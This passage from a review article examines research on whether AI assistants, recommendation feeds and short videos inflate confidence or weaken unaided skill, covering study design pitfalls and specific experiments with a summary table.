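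The method would be easy to add to an experiment on assistants. After practice, people could close the chat, explain one solution in their own words, and predict their score a second time. Writing the explanation is a kind of practice, so the control group would have to write one too.

### Measuring both in a real classroom

In the Harvard physics experiment, active classes raised test scores but lowered how much students felt they had learned. Students filled in the survey before taking the test, so finding the test hard could not have affected their answers.

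Deslauriers and colleagues also designed the study to rule out other explanations. The two rooms swapped methods, so a student who rates everything highly would have done so for both. Each instructor taught one active class and one lecture, with the same slides and handouts for both. A colleague who had not seen those materials wrote the tests from a list of learning objectives, and the instructors never saw the tests, so they could not teach to them. Only 8 of 157 students declined or failed to finish. The team ran the procedure in two courses and got the same pattern in both.

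Students rated their agreement with the main survey item, "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", on a five-point scale. The researchers combined it with three related items, including one about the instructor's effectiveness. The combined score partly measures how much students liked the class, but the main item alone gave almost identical results.

The researchers reported the two effects separately and were right not to subtract one from the other, because strongly agreeing that one "learned a great deal" is not a prediction of a particular score. The experiment shows that the feeling of learning and the test scores moved in opposite directions. It can't show that the students in the lecture were overconfident, since they may have learned a great deal and still learned less than they would have in the other room. To measure overconfidence, the researchers would have had to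 ask students how many of the twelve questions they expected to get right.

The team also looked for what produced the feeling of learning. Students who rated the instructor as more effective reported about half a standard deviation more learning, and once the analysis included that rating, whether the class had been active no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. Deslauriers and colleagues took this as evidence that students judge their learning by how smoothly the class runs. In interviews, students said they understood "effective" mainly as clear, organised and flowing. Still, "the instructor was effective" and "I learned a great deal" are similar opinions, so the two ratings would probably correlate even if smoothness had no influence.

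This kind of survey can also favour interactive teaching over lectures. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* used almost the same items with 146 second-year students. Felt learning was 0.56 standard deviations higher in the interactive sessions, and test scores were 0.27 higher.

In the medical trial, felt learning and skill seem to agree overall, but not among the stronger students. Almost all of the gain in test scores came from students whose first-year grades were in the lower half. Those in the upper half scored only 0.05 standard deviations higher after the interactive session, which could easily be chance, yet their felt learning rose by 0.48. This fits poorly with the idea that stronger students judge their own progress better, though the twelve-question test may have left them little room to improve.

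Surveys without a test cannot distinguish felt understanding from real skill. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77 per cent of students in classrooms with little group activity agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5 per cent in classrooms with a lot of it. That difference alone could mean that students learn less from group work, or that they learn more but feel they have learned less.

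### Ways to get a wrong answer

Even a randomised experiment can mislead if more people drop out of one group than the other. Suppose each group has ten people who would score 1 through 10, an average of 5.5, and the assistant has no effect on skill. If the three weakest people in the control group find practising alone frustrating and quit before the test, the remaining controls average 7, and the assistant appears to have lowered its users' scores by 1.5 points. Excluding people who fail an attention check can cause the same bias if one group fails more often. Researchers can report how many people each group lost and use pretest scores to check whether those who stayed were still similar across groups.

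Removing the assistant changes the screen and the routine as well as the help available. In the fraction experiment, a chat panel sat beside each practice problem and then disappeared for the test. Someone used to typing her thoughts into the panel may need a few minutes to adjust. If assistant users got two fewer questions right than controls on the first half of a test but matched them on the second half, that would look more like a disrupted routine than a missing skill, although they may also have been relearning the skill as they went. Giving both groups a few warm-up problems without the panel would help. Recording how long people spend on each question can also show whether they tried and failed or gave up quickly.

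Taking a pretest may change how much people feel they know about a topic. In the news-feed experiment by Ruzzante and colleagues, felt knowledge rose even for topics that people's feeds had not covered, perhaps because a questionnaire two weeks earlier had made them notice those topics or look them up. If everyone takes the same pretest, random assignment spreads this effect evenly between groups, but researchers who only compared scores before and after would attribute the whole rise to the system. In a *Solomon four-group design*, only half of the people in each group take the pretest, so researchers can measure the pretest's effect.

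A test that is too easy can hide both gains and losses. If the control group averages 9.6 out of 10, an assistant can raise the average by at most 0.4. Self-ratings have the same limit, since someone who already claims 95 per cent knowledge can rise by only five points. Test difficulty also affects measured bias in self-estimates, because nobody can overestimate a perfect score or underestimate a zero. An easier test will therefore tend to make people look more modest.

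People in the control group can also use AI secretly, which makes the measured loss of skill too small or too large, depending on when they do it. Suppose people who practise alone later score 7 on a test and people who practise with an assistant score 5, a real loss of 2 points. If half of the control group secretly practises with ChatGPT, that half will also score 5. The group's average will fall to 6, and the experiment will find a loss of only 1 point. If the control group practises alone but uses ChatGPT during the test, its average will rise above 7 and the loss will look larger than it is.

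Maier and colleagues asked participants at the end whether they had been honest and excluded 11 of them, but this method identifies only people who admit to cheating. They also paid everyone the same regardless of score, which removed one reason to cheat. Supervised testing guards better against cheating, but it is expensive and less like being at home.

#### Regression to the mean

A less obvious error affects claims about who is most overconfident. In 1999 Kruger and Dunning argued that people with little skill in a subject also lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes. To chart this *Dunning-Kruger effect*, researchers usually group people by test score, then compare each group's scores with its members' estimates of how they did. The lowest scorers greatly overestimate themselves, and the highest scorers often underestimate themselves.

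Luck alone can produce some of that pattern. Suppose everyone in a class has the same skill, enough to average five out of ten, and correctly predicts a five. Half are unlucky and score four, and the other half are lucky and score six. The bottom half then look overconfident by one question, and the top half look underconfident by one. On a second test, both halves would average five.

This is *regression to the mean*. When two measurements are imperfectly related, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. Shiffrin and colleagues use the example of a student with an extremely high midterm mark, who will probably get a less extreme mark on the final exam without having become less able. The usual Dunning-Kruger chart cannot show how much of its pattern comes from regression and how much from poor self-knowledge. To test whether an assistant makes weak students especially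 overconfident, an experimenter should sort students by pretest score and measure their bias on the final test.

Regression to the mean can also mislead researchers who match people instead of assigning them at random. Suppose students who choose to use an assistant average 4 on a first test, non-users average 8, and neither group changes over the term. A researcher tries to make the comparison fair by selecting students from both groups who scored 6. That score was partly good luck for the users and partly bad luck for the non-users, so on the next test the users might average 5 and the non-users 7. The assistant would then appear to have lowered scores by two points, even though neither group changed.

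Shiffrin and colleagues describe the classic version of this problem, which the statistician Frederic Lord published in 1967 using boys' and girls' weights instead of test scores. Lord thought the conclusion from matching was absurd, and they agree. Some respected statisticians have defended it, partly because statisticians disagree about which causal question the comparison answers. Random assignment avoids the dispute because the groups start with the same average, apart from chance differences.

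#### Scales that don't match

Subtracting knowledge from confidence makes sense only when both use the same unit. Ruzzante and colleagues' index subtracts a test score from a general self-rating, and these use different units. Someone who knows almost nothing about feline immunodeficiency might honestly rate herself at 10 out of 100, guess "true" or "false" on all ten statements, and get five right by luck. Her index would be 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, which makes her look badly underconfident. The researchers offered a "don't know" option, which should reduce guessing, but a self-rating of 50 still isn't equivalent to five correct statements.

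Converting confidence and skill scores to standard deviations puts the average person at zero on each scale, so the average bias is zero even if everyone is overconfident. Standardised scores can show that one group gained more confidence than another, or that confidence rose while skill fell, but they can't show whether people think they know more than they do. To measure that, a researcher can ask, "How many of these ten statements do you expect to judge correctly?"

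## Do recommendation feeds and videos raise confidence more than knowledge?

Researchers who study feeds and videos usually ask people how much they think they know about a topic or how sure they are of each answer. They seldom ask how many test questions people expect to get right, and some test only memory. They have also tested different parts of the experience, since a feed chooses which items people see, often shows a headline in place of an article, and may break a subject into short clips. A finding that clips are bad for memory would not be evidence against the recommender that picked them.

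### A recommender that hid part of the subject

In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner (2025) tested a recommender on a subject nobody could already know. They invented crystal-like "aliens" that belonged to eight categories and varied in six features, such as brightness, curvature and orientation. Participants clicked on grey boxes to reveal the features. After 128 study rounds of one alien each, they sorted new aliens into categories and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10.

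The control group saw all eight categories equally often and had instructions to uncover every feature. A self-directed group chose which categories to study and which features to uncover. For three other groups, a recommender picked the aliens. (These three differed in details, such as whether the program also decided the order in which features appeared.)

*Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the team recruited 343 people online and analysed 200, after excluding incomplete or poor-quality sessions. The researchers ran all five conditions with two sets of categories, which made ten groups of 20. In one set the categories formed a ring, each resembling its neighbours, and in the other they followed no pattern. Other people learned a third set, which may account for some of the 143 not analysed. If the exclusions fell unevenly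 across the groups, they could have biased the comparison.

The recommender's aim was to get people to uncover as many features as possible, much as a video site aims for watch time. It was a simplified version of a method that Covington and colleagues described for YouTube in 2016. In each round it did the following:

1. It estimated how likely the person was to uncover each feature. If she had uncovered a feature on *k* of the *n* aliens so far, the estimate was (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The estimate therefore started at one half, and someone who had uncovered brightness on 8 of her first 10 aliens would have an estimate of 9/12, or 0.75.
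2. It predicted what share of the six features she would uncover on each of 32 aliens. The prediction was *μ* = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*ᵀ*Bu*)), where *u* is the list of her six estimates and *x* is the list of the alien's six feature values. *B* is a grid of 36 weights that links the two. The researchers had fitted it to the clicks of the self-directed group.
3. It kept the 12 aliens with the highest predictions and drew one of them at random, with better odds for higher predictions. An alien with a prediction of 0.9 was one and a half times as likely to appear as one with 0.6. The 20 aliens below the cutoff could not appear in that round.

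Her clicks on the new alien then changed the estimates for the next round. These calculations don't use categories, so a whole category could drop out of someone's session by accident.

Of the 120 people whose aliens the recommender chose, 109 never saw at least one of the eight categories. Dolan reports that they also uncovered fewer features than the other groups, and that the number fell as the session went on. The self-directed group could have chosen just as narrowly, but they covered the eight categories almost evenly.

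It is less clear how much this damaged what people learned. People in the recommender groups made more sorting errors than the controls, but this is partly inevitable, since they couldn't learn the name of a category they never saw. The strength of the evidence also depends on how errors are counted. Bahg and colleagues used *Bayes factors*, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. For plain accuracy with the ring of categories, the data were only 1.4 to 2.2 times as probable if the recommender did harm as if it made no difference, which is very weak evidence. With the patternless set, the range was 3.4 to 10.

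The researchers' main measure gives extra weight to repeated confusions. Suppose someone gets four aliens from one category wrong. If she puts them in four different wrong categories, her error score is √(4² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²), or about 4.5. If she puts all four in the same wrong category, it is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. On this measure, the data were about 4 to 30 times as probable if the recommender did harm as if it did not. This weighting is arguably reasonable, because someone who calls every unfamiliar alien a Type 3 has a definite false belief, while someone who guesses at random just doesn't know the answer.

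Two other results are less supportive. When people judged whether pairs of aliens belonged to the same category, there was no good evidence that the recommender groups did worse than the controls, and for one recommender group the evidence favoured no difference. With the third set of categories, even the controls confused similar categories so often that the recommender had no detectable effect.

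#### Sure about categories they had never seen

When participants met an alien from a category they had never seen, they could give a confidence rating near zero or choose a category name they had not yet seen in use. They rarely chose such a name and instead put the alien into a category they knew, according to The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms Are Quietly Changing How Your Brain Learns, New Study Warns*. When they were wrong, they also tended to be more confident about categories they had hardly seen than about familiar ones, so their doubts would be little help in deciding which answers to check. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis of trends and was less clear with the third set of categories, so it needs replication.

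*The effects of personalization on category learning* (Bahg, Day and colleagues, 2022), an early account of the experiment, offers an explanation based on a model of attention fitted to the data. In that model, confidence rises if people assume that the features they haven't looked at resemble those they have already seen. Suppose a woman habitually uncovers only brightness and curvature. A new alien matches Type 3 on both, so she assumes the other four features match too and feels sure of her answer. If she had uncovered them, she might have found that none of them matched.

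Simulated learners in *How personalization guides (or distorts) learning* also became overconfident, which suggests that the effect can arise without vanity or wishful thinking.

#### From aliens to real feeds

An advantage of the artificial task is that participants had no prior opinions about the aliens. People come to a political feed with opinions, so it is hard to tell whether the feed made them overconfident or they already were. If the result holds up, a recommender that optimizes only for clicks can leave people thinking they understand a whole subject when they have seen only part of it, even when they have no prior opinion to defend.

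The controls had to uncover every feature and the other groups didn't, so some of the difference from the control group could come from looking less closely, regardless of how the aliens were chosen. The self-directed group makes this less likely, since its members could skip features and still sorted about as well as the controls. But no group saw randomly chosen aliens and was also free to skip features.

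The test also treated all eight categories as equally worth knowing. Someone who watches only Korean thrillers loses very little if those are all she wants, provided she doesn't mistake them for Korean cinema in general. She also knows that other films exist and can search for them, while people in the recommender's groups had to take the aliens they were given. Ohio State University's *How personalized algorithms lead to a distorted view of reality* (2025), which announced the study, suggested that the algorithms behind sites like YouTube impair learning. That claim goes well beyond what the experiment tested, since it used 32 aliens and a much simplified recommender.

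People may also be more cautious when they know that what they see is filtered. Zhong and Deng (2026), in *When Personalization Backfires*, showed 200 people the same reviews but described them either as a summary of all the reviews or as a selection based on personal preferences. People who thought they were reading a selection were less confident in their decisions, apparently because they wondered what was missing. Choosing from reviews is very different from learning categories, but the result suggests that a plain notice about filtering, which no group in the alien experiment received, might remove some of the overconfidence.

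### Headlines in a news feed

A news feed could also make people overconfident just by showing them headlines. Someone who scrolls past six posts about artificial sweeteners may learn almost nothing about the subject, but the familiarity alone might make her feel better informed.

Ruzzante and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which people who saw more article previews thought they knew more, but their factual knowledge did not match. *A little bit of knowledge* (Anspach, Jennings and Arceneaux, 2019) compared people who scrolled through previews with people who saw no news. In *Illusion of knowledge through Facebook news?* (Schäfer, 2020), the comparison group saw only two headlines. One study was about artificial sweeteners and the other about genetically modified food.

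Neither study measured how much people thought they knew before they scrolled. This matters less if the researchers assigned people at random. Leaving out a pretest also kept it from affecting how much people felt they knew afterward. But each study covered only one topic, so the results might not hold for others.

Ruzzante and colleagues ran a larger and stricter test as a *registered report*, meaning that reviewers accepted the design before any data were collected, so the results could not influence their decision. First, 828 native Italian speakers rated their knowledge of six topics: abortion, climate change, evolution, anxiety drugs, a feline immune disease and *I Promessi Sposi*, a novel that Italians read at school. Two weeks later they scrolled through an imitation of Facebook that mixed posts on two of the topics with unrelated posts. Each news post had a title, a picture and a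 short description, and participants could react or comment but could not open the article. They then rated their knowledge of all six topics again and took a ten-statement test on each.

Felt knowledge of the topics in the feed rose significantly (*p* = 0.017), but it also rose for most of the other topics. The extra rise for topics in the feed was only 0.73 points on the hundred-point scale, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.188). A study that looked only at the topics in the feed might have reported that feeds inflate confidence.

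The standard error of that estimate was 0.55 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.8, which makes a large effect unlikely. The main reason for caution is that many participants failed attention checks. If only half of the participants looked at the posts, the effect on those who did could be twice as large, but it would probably still be under four points out of a hundred.

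The gap between how much people thought they knew and how they scored on a test was no larger for topics in the feed either. People overestimated their knowledge on four of the topics whether or not they had just scrolled past posts about them. Ruzzante and colleagues suggest that people may already have been too overconfident for a few posts to add anything. That can't be the whole explanation, because people underestimated their knowledge of anxiety drugs and the feline disease, so their confidence had room to rise. The researchers also expected larger effects for topics that people felt personally involved in, such as abortion, but did not find them.

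It is hard to say why Schäfer found an effect with six posts and this study found none with eight. The topics and comparison groups both differed. The null result probably deserves more weight, since it comes from a preregistered test with six topics. But the study covered one short session, while people see the same subjects in their feeds for months. It also didn't test a recommender, because the posts appeared in random order and participants' clicks didn't affect what came next.

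#### "The news will find me"

Repeated exposure might also matter if people come to rely on the feed to keep them informed. Gil de Zúñiga and colleagues (2017) called this the *news-finds-me* perception. People who have it believe they are well informed because important news will reach them through other people's posts, so they see less need to look for it. Ruzzante and colleagues report that, in the 2017 paper's survey, people with this belief knew less about politics than people without it. Later surveys found that heavier social media users tended to know less and to overrate what they knew.

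These are correlations, and a person with little interest in politics might both know less and leave the news to others, whatever her feed contains. The problem is also older than social media. In a 2001 study of an election for governor in Michigan, Park found a wider gap between perceived and actual knowledge among people who followed the news more and among those who felt more involved in the issues.

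The experiments that Ruzzante and colleagues review suggest that people don't learn much from feeds, which makes relying on them more of a problem. Bode (2016) found that people could remember what type of political video they had watched on Facebook but had trouble with the details, and Feezell and Ortiz (2021) found that people learned few facts from scrolling through news.

### Watching someone else do it

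Watching a video of a skill can feel much like learning it, perhaps because the video shows every step. *Easier seen than done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports six experiments on this feeling, with 2,225 people. The more often people watched someone else perform a skill, the more they believed they could do it too. They expected repeated watching to improve their performance, but it did not when they tried tasks such as throwing darts, doing the moonwalk and playing an online game.

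This is better evidence of false confidence than anything in the news-feed studies, because Kardas and O'Brien compared people's predictions with how they then did on the same task. They think viewers learn which steps to take but not how the steps feel. In the last experiment, people watched someone juggle and then held the pins. Holding the pins, even without trying to juggle, made them more modest about how much they had improved. A video site could apply this by giving viewers something small to do after a clip.

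The result may not fully apply to feeds, because participants watched the same performance repeatedly, while a feed usually moves on to something else. Participants also didn't practice between watching and trying it themselves, and watching may help more once practice begins. For example, a novice baker who already knows the order of the steps can give all her attention to the dough. She may have learned something from watching that her first loaf doesn't show, like the rats that learned the maze before there was food in it.

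### Short clips and memory

Recommenders for short video also deliver subjects in fragments. Meiting Wei, Guang-Heng Dong and colleagues tested the effect of this fragmentation without a recommender. In one experiment, which Petrova (2026) describes in *Brain scans shed light on how short videos impair memory*, 57 students learned about a little-known tourist destination. Some watched a continuous ten-minute video, and others watched seven clips with the same total length, core information and number of words. On a multiple-choice test immediately afterwards, students who had watched the continuous video got about 66 per cent right, and those who had watched the clips got 43 per cent.

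The students took the test in a brain scanner. Those who had seen the clips showed less activity in three regions that the researchers associate with combining details, searching memory and understanding language. The test scores show that these students remembered less, and the scans may help explain why.

Wei, Dong and colleagues then ran larger experiments, again with travel footage, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Neuroscientists shed light on the illusion of learning from short videos*. In the first, 180 students thought they were watching videos to relax and then got a surprise quiz. In the second, 185 students knew that a test was coming. The clips led to lower scores both times, so paying less attention to clips when there is no reason to remember them can't fully explain the effect.

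Students in the second experiment took another test the next day, and those who had watched the clips had forgotten a larger share of what they first knew. The clips therefore showed no sign of the delayed benefit that students got from practising mixed geometry problems. One likely reason is that the geometry students had to work out which method each problem needed, while the viewers only had to keep watching.

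The comparison may be unfair to short video. The researchers broke up a continuous account and put filler between the pieces, such as silent drone footage of landscapes, whereas many clips on real platforms are self-contained. Petrova notes that dividing an hour-long lecture into coherent chapters, which are also short videos, helps students remember. So lost continuity may explain the lower scores better than short length does. The students also couldn't swipe to skip a dull clip or replay a good one.

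Other unusual ways of watching seem to do less harm. *Split-Screen Distraction* reports two preregistered studies, with 75 and 100 people, of watching two videos side by side. The researchers expected this format to hurt memory but found no strong evidence that it did. The retailer Digitec's magazine describes research in which people remembered information less well from video than from text. Watching entertaining clips beforehand did not measurably reduce what they learned, though it seemed to make their thinking more superficial.

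None of these memory results establishes overconfidence. The headline of Petrova's article on the larger experiments refers to an "illusion of learning", but the article mentions no measure of how much the students thought they had learned. A student who expects to score about 43 per cent after watching clips, and does, has learned less but is not overconfident. It's quite possible that smooth, lively clips make people overestimate what they remember, but to test this, a researcher would have to ask them to predict their scores before taking the test.

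### Evidence from live platforms

Very little of this evidence comes from people using their own feeds. The surveys cover such people, but they can't separate a feed's effect from its users' habits. Experiments on live platforms could separate the two, and a few have measured knowledge. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of deactivating Facebook around the 2020 US election, in a project with 35,000 social media users. According to Ruzzante and colleagues, deactivation in that study had no significant effect on overall political knowledge.

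That result counts equally against strong claims that Facebook makes people ignorant and claims that it keeps them informed. It doesn't isolate the recommender's effect, because deactivating an account removes friends' posts, advertisements and arguments in the comments as well as the ranking. People may also have replaced Facebook with other sources of news.

No published field experiment seems to have changed what a live feed shows and then measured both knowledge and confidence. A deactivation study could also measure confidence by adding one survey question that asks people how many of the knowledge questions they expect to answer correctly.

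## Are people less able on their own after using an AI assistant?

Researchers have measured unaided skill more often after people use an AI assistant than after they scroll through a feed. Most of these experiments last about an hour or less. In several, people who had used the assistant did worse once they had to work alone. In one careful experiment they did better, and other studies found no clear difference.

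### Maths lessons in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment with the Turkish pupils whose results resembled the probability student's. Nearly a thousand pupils in three grades reviewed material from their maths course in two-part sessions. In the first part, they worked through practice problems with their notes and textbook. One group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Another had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions, prepared with teachers' help, to give hints instead of answers. A third group had no AI. In the second part, everyone took an exam alone, without notes or textbook.

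During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the control group, which had no AI, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. On the exam, which pupils took without AI later in the same session, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group. These are percentages of the control group's grade, so "17 per cent lower" could mean 50 instead of 60.

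Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that he "wasn't expecting AI to harm student learning". Judging by the chat logs, one reason for the harm may be that pupils with GPT Base often just asked for the solution and copied it.

GPT Base also answered only about half of the problems correctly, according to The Hechinger Report. Its arithmetic was wrong 8 per cent of the time, and its method was wrong 42 per cent of the time. A pupil who copied a wrong method was practising a mistake, which is a different problem from not practising at all. GPT Tutor made far fewer mistakes because the researchers had given it the correct solutions. Pupils were assigned a chatbot at random, so something about GPT Tutor did prevent most of the loss, but it could have been the hints, the correct solutions or both.

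### Three experiments with GPT-5

In the experiments reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), the researchers gave the assistant, GPT-5, the correct solution to every problem. Wrong answers therefore can't explain why people persisted less and did worse on their own, and more accurate models won't necessarily remove the harm.

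For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 354 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants worked on fraction problems that began with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and built up to three-step calculations. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems and could type "answer?" to get the solution. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and set three more problems. The control group did all 15 alone. Everyone saw the correct solution after a wrong answer, and anyone could skip a problem without penalty.

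The assistant group solved 57 per cent of the last three problems and the control group 74 per cent, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. But by then the groups were no longer comparable. Liu and colleagues wanted to leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People in the control group had to solve those three themselves, while people in the assistant group could copy the answers. This exclusion and an attention check left 185 of the 191 people in the assistant group but only 120 of the 163 controls.

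In principle, this flaw could account for the whole result. Excluding people from the assistant group at the same rate as controls would have removed about 44 more people. If those 44 had solved none of the final problems, the remaining 141 would have averaged about 75 per cent, slightly better than the controls. That assumption is extreme, since even people who are bad at fractions get some problems right, but the possible bias makes the first experiment weak evidence on its own.

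Liu and colleagues pointed out the problem and fixed it in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first took a pretest of three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who got all three wrong. The groups lost similar shares of people, 11.7 per cent with the assistant and 12.9 per cent without. The controls also had a sidebar during practice, which showed solutions they had already seen. It disappeared before the final problems, so both groups saw the same change of screen.

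The loss shrank but did not disappear. The assistant group solved 71 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for the controls. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36), or less than a fifth of a problem per person on a three-problem test.

The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, a US college admissions test. After five questions with GPT-5, people answered three alone and got 76 per cent right, against 89 per cent for the control group. The difference, 0.42 standard deviations, is estimated from only 168 people and could be much too high or too low. Still, it suggests that the loss extends beyond arithmetic.

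#### Giving up sooner

People who had used the assistant also skipped more of the final problems. In the first experiment they skipped 20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for controls. In the reading experiment the rates were 8 and 1 per cent. In the second experiment they were 10 and 7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues read this as a loss of persistence and suggest two causes. People who have just been getting answers in seconds may find working unaided slow and tiresome. They have also had fewer chances to learn that they can solve such problems if they keep trying.

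They describe skipping as a measure of motivation that is independent of ability, which seems too strong. A person who can't multiply fractions has little reason to type in a wrong answer when she could press "skip". Skipping also doesn't explain all of the lower scores. Of the problems they attempted in the second experiment, the assistant group solved about 79 per cent and the controls about 83 per cent. In the reading experiment, the figures were about 83 and 90 per cent. The real difference in skill may be larger, because people probably skipped the problems they found hardest, and the assistant group skipped more.

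### Programmers learning a new library

People in Liu and colleagues' experiments were mostly practising things they had learned at school. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something new for work. They recruited 52 software developers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

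Developers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than the controls (0.74 standard deviations). They did not finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant. Four of the 26 controls ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with the assistant finished it.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The control group had run into more errors while working and had to fix them without help, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. People who later have to check code written by an assistant will need this skill.

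The experiment had only 26 people in each group, so its estimate of the loss is rough. A 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the published figures would run from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The loss was 1.7 standard deviations in an earlier pilot with 20 people, but early estimates from small samples often shrink in later studies.

The pilots also showed how hard it is to keep a control group away from AI. In the first pilot, 35 per cent of participants told not to use AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings only reduced this to about 25 per cent. Shen and Tamkin then recruited people through a different site and checked recordings of their screens.

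### A surprise test after 45 days

All of these tests came right after practice, so they can't show whether the losses last. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 however they liked. The other half could use books, course notes and search engines but no AI. About 45 days later, he invited them all back without saying why and gave them a 20-question multiple-choice test.

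The 43 ChatGPT users who came back got 57.5 per cent right, and the 42 other students got 68.5 per cent. The difference was 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for an educational experiment. The ChatGPT users had also spent less time preparing, an average of 3.2 hours compared with 5.8.

This result is less reliable than it looks. Barcaui did not check whether the control group avoided AI, though if some of them used it, the true loss is probably larger than the measured one. The test is a more serious problem. Each student prepared one topic, but the 20 questions covered all the topics evenly. If there were ten topics, for example, only two questions would concern a student's own, so forgetting all of it could lower her score by at most two points, which is less than the average gap of 2.2 points between the groups. Students may have picked up general background while preparing, or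 learned from one another's talks. But the two groups may also have known different amounts from the start. Barcaui's baseline questionnaire covered students' experience with AI and their academic record, but not their knowledge of the topics.

Barcaui concludes that ChatGPT users forgot faster, but showing this would have required testing everyone soon after the talks as well. His forgetting curves start both groups at 100 per cent, so the students who used ChatGPT may have learned less and then forgotten at the normal rate.

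### Experiments that found gains or no clear loss

The best evidence that an ordinary chatbot can help people learn comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In supervised computer rooms, 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States each had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. All had a short introductory text and could look things up online. In a randomly chosen half of the rooms, students could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and about 70 per cent of them used some form of generative AI.

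Everyone then took a five-question test without help. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later, they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead on ten new questions. They also received somewhat higher marks for the essays they wrote that day, again without AI.

The gain after a week is less certain than the immediate one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.44 standard deviations. In the July version of Contractor and Reyes's paper, the estimate was 0.27 and the interval excluded zero, but the estimate in the October version is lower.

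Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. The July version reports that students with AI access were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the first test. The researchers roughly estimate that this could account for about a third of the gain on that test. It would not directly explain a gain on different questions a week later.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in the right order. People first solved some puzzles alone. During the next 20 minutes, some of them could press a button to learn the correct position of one object. Each request deducted a small part of the point they would earn for solving the puzzle, and one group lost almost twice as much per request as another. Finally, everyone solved more puzzles alone.

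Among the 124 people in the analysis, those who'd had help placed as many objects correctly in the final puzzles as those who'd had none. But people who'd had the cheaper help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who'd had none and 87 for people who'd had the more expensive help. Easy access to help may have made them slower.

This experiment provides less evidence about AI assistants than its title suggests. The helper was a simulation that was always right and explained nothing, so participants couldn't learn from it as a student can from a good explanation. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did, which would make any harm harder to detect.

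Research on programming courses is also inconclusive. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 students, from middle school to university. Students who learned with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, but the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.47.

That average mixes assisted and unaided performance. In three of the studies, students who had learned with AI could use it in the exam, and they scored much higher than those who had learned without it, by 0.76 standard deviations. In the seven studies where students could not use AI in the exam, the difference was −0.06, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24. So in these courses AI seems to have raised marks mainly when students could still use it. But only four of the ten studies were true experiments, and the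 rest may have compared groups that already differed.

The table lists the individual experiments. A negative number means people who had practised with the assistant did worse alone. The figure for the Turkish pupils refers to GPT Base and comes from Contractor and Reyes, who converted other researchers' results to standard deviations.

| Experiment | Task | Assistant | When the test took place | Unaided difference (standard deviations) |
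|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | School maths | GPT-4 | Same session | −0.19 |
| Liu and colleagues, first | Fractions | GPT-5 | Immediately | −0.45 (flawed exclusions) |
| Liu and colleagues, second | Fractions | GPT-5 | Immediately | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, third | Reading | GPT-5 | Immediately | −0.42 |
| Shen and Tamkin | New Python library | GPT-4o | Immediately | −0.74 |
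| Barcaui | Preparing a talk | GPT-4 | After 45 days | −0.68 |
| Contractor and Reyes | New topic and essay | GPT-4o | Immediately | +0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes | New topic and essay | GPT-4o | After a week | +0.21 |
| Wu and colleagues | Logic puzzles | Simulated helper | Immediately | No clear difference in accuracy |

The two largest losses come from the two smallest samples, of 52 and 85 people. The Turkish experiment and the repaired fraction experiment were much bigger, and both found a loss of about 0.2. That is probably a better guess at how much people practising a skill lose after one session of unrestricted help.

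### Why do the results disagree?

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing one with another can suggest a cause but can't establish it.

#### Answers or explanations

How well people do on their own afterwards may depend most on what they ask the assistant for. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 56 per cent of the students with access to ChatGPT asked it to explain a concept, and 29 per cent asked it to draft text. In the second fraction experiment, 61 per cent of the assistant group said they had mainly used GPT-5 to get answers.

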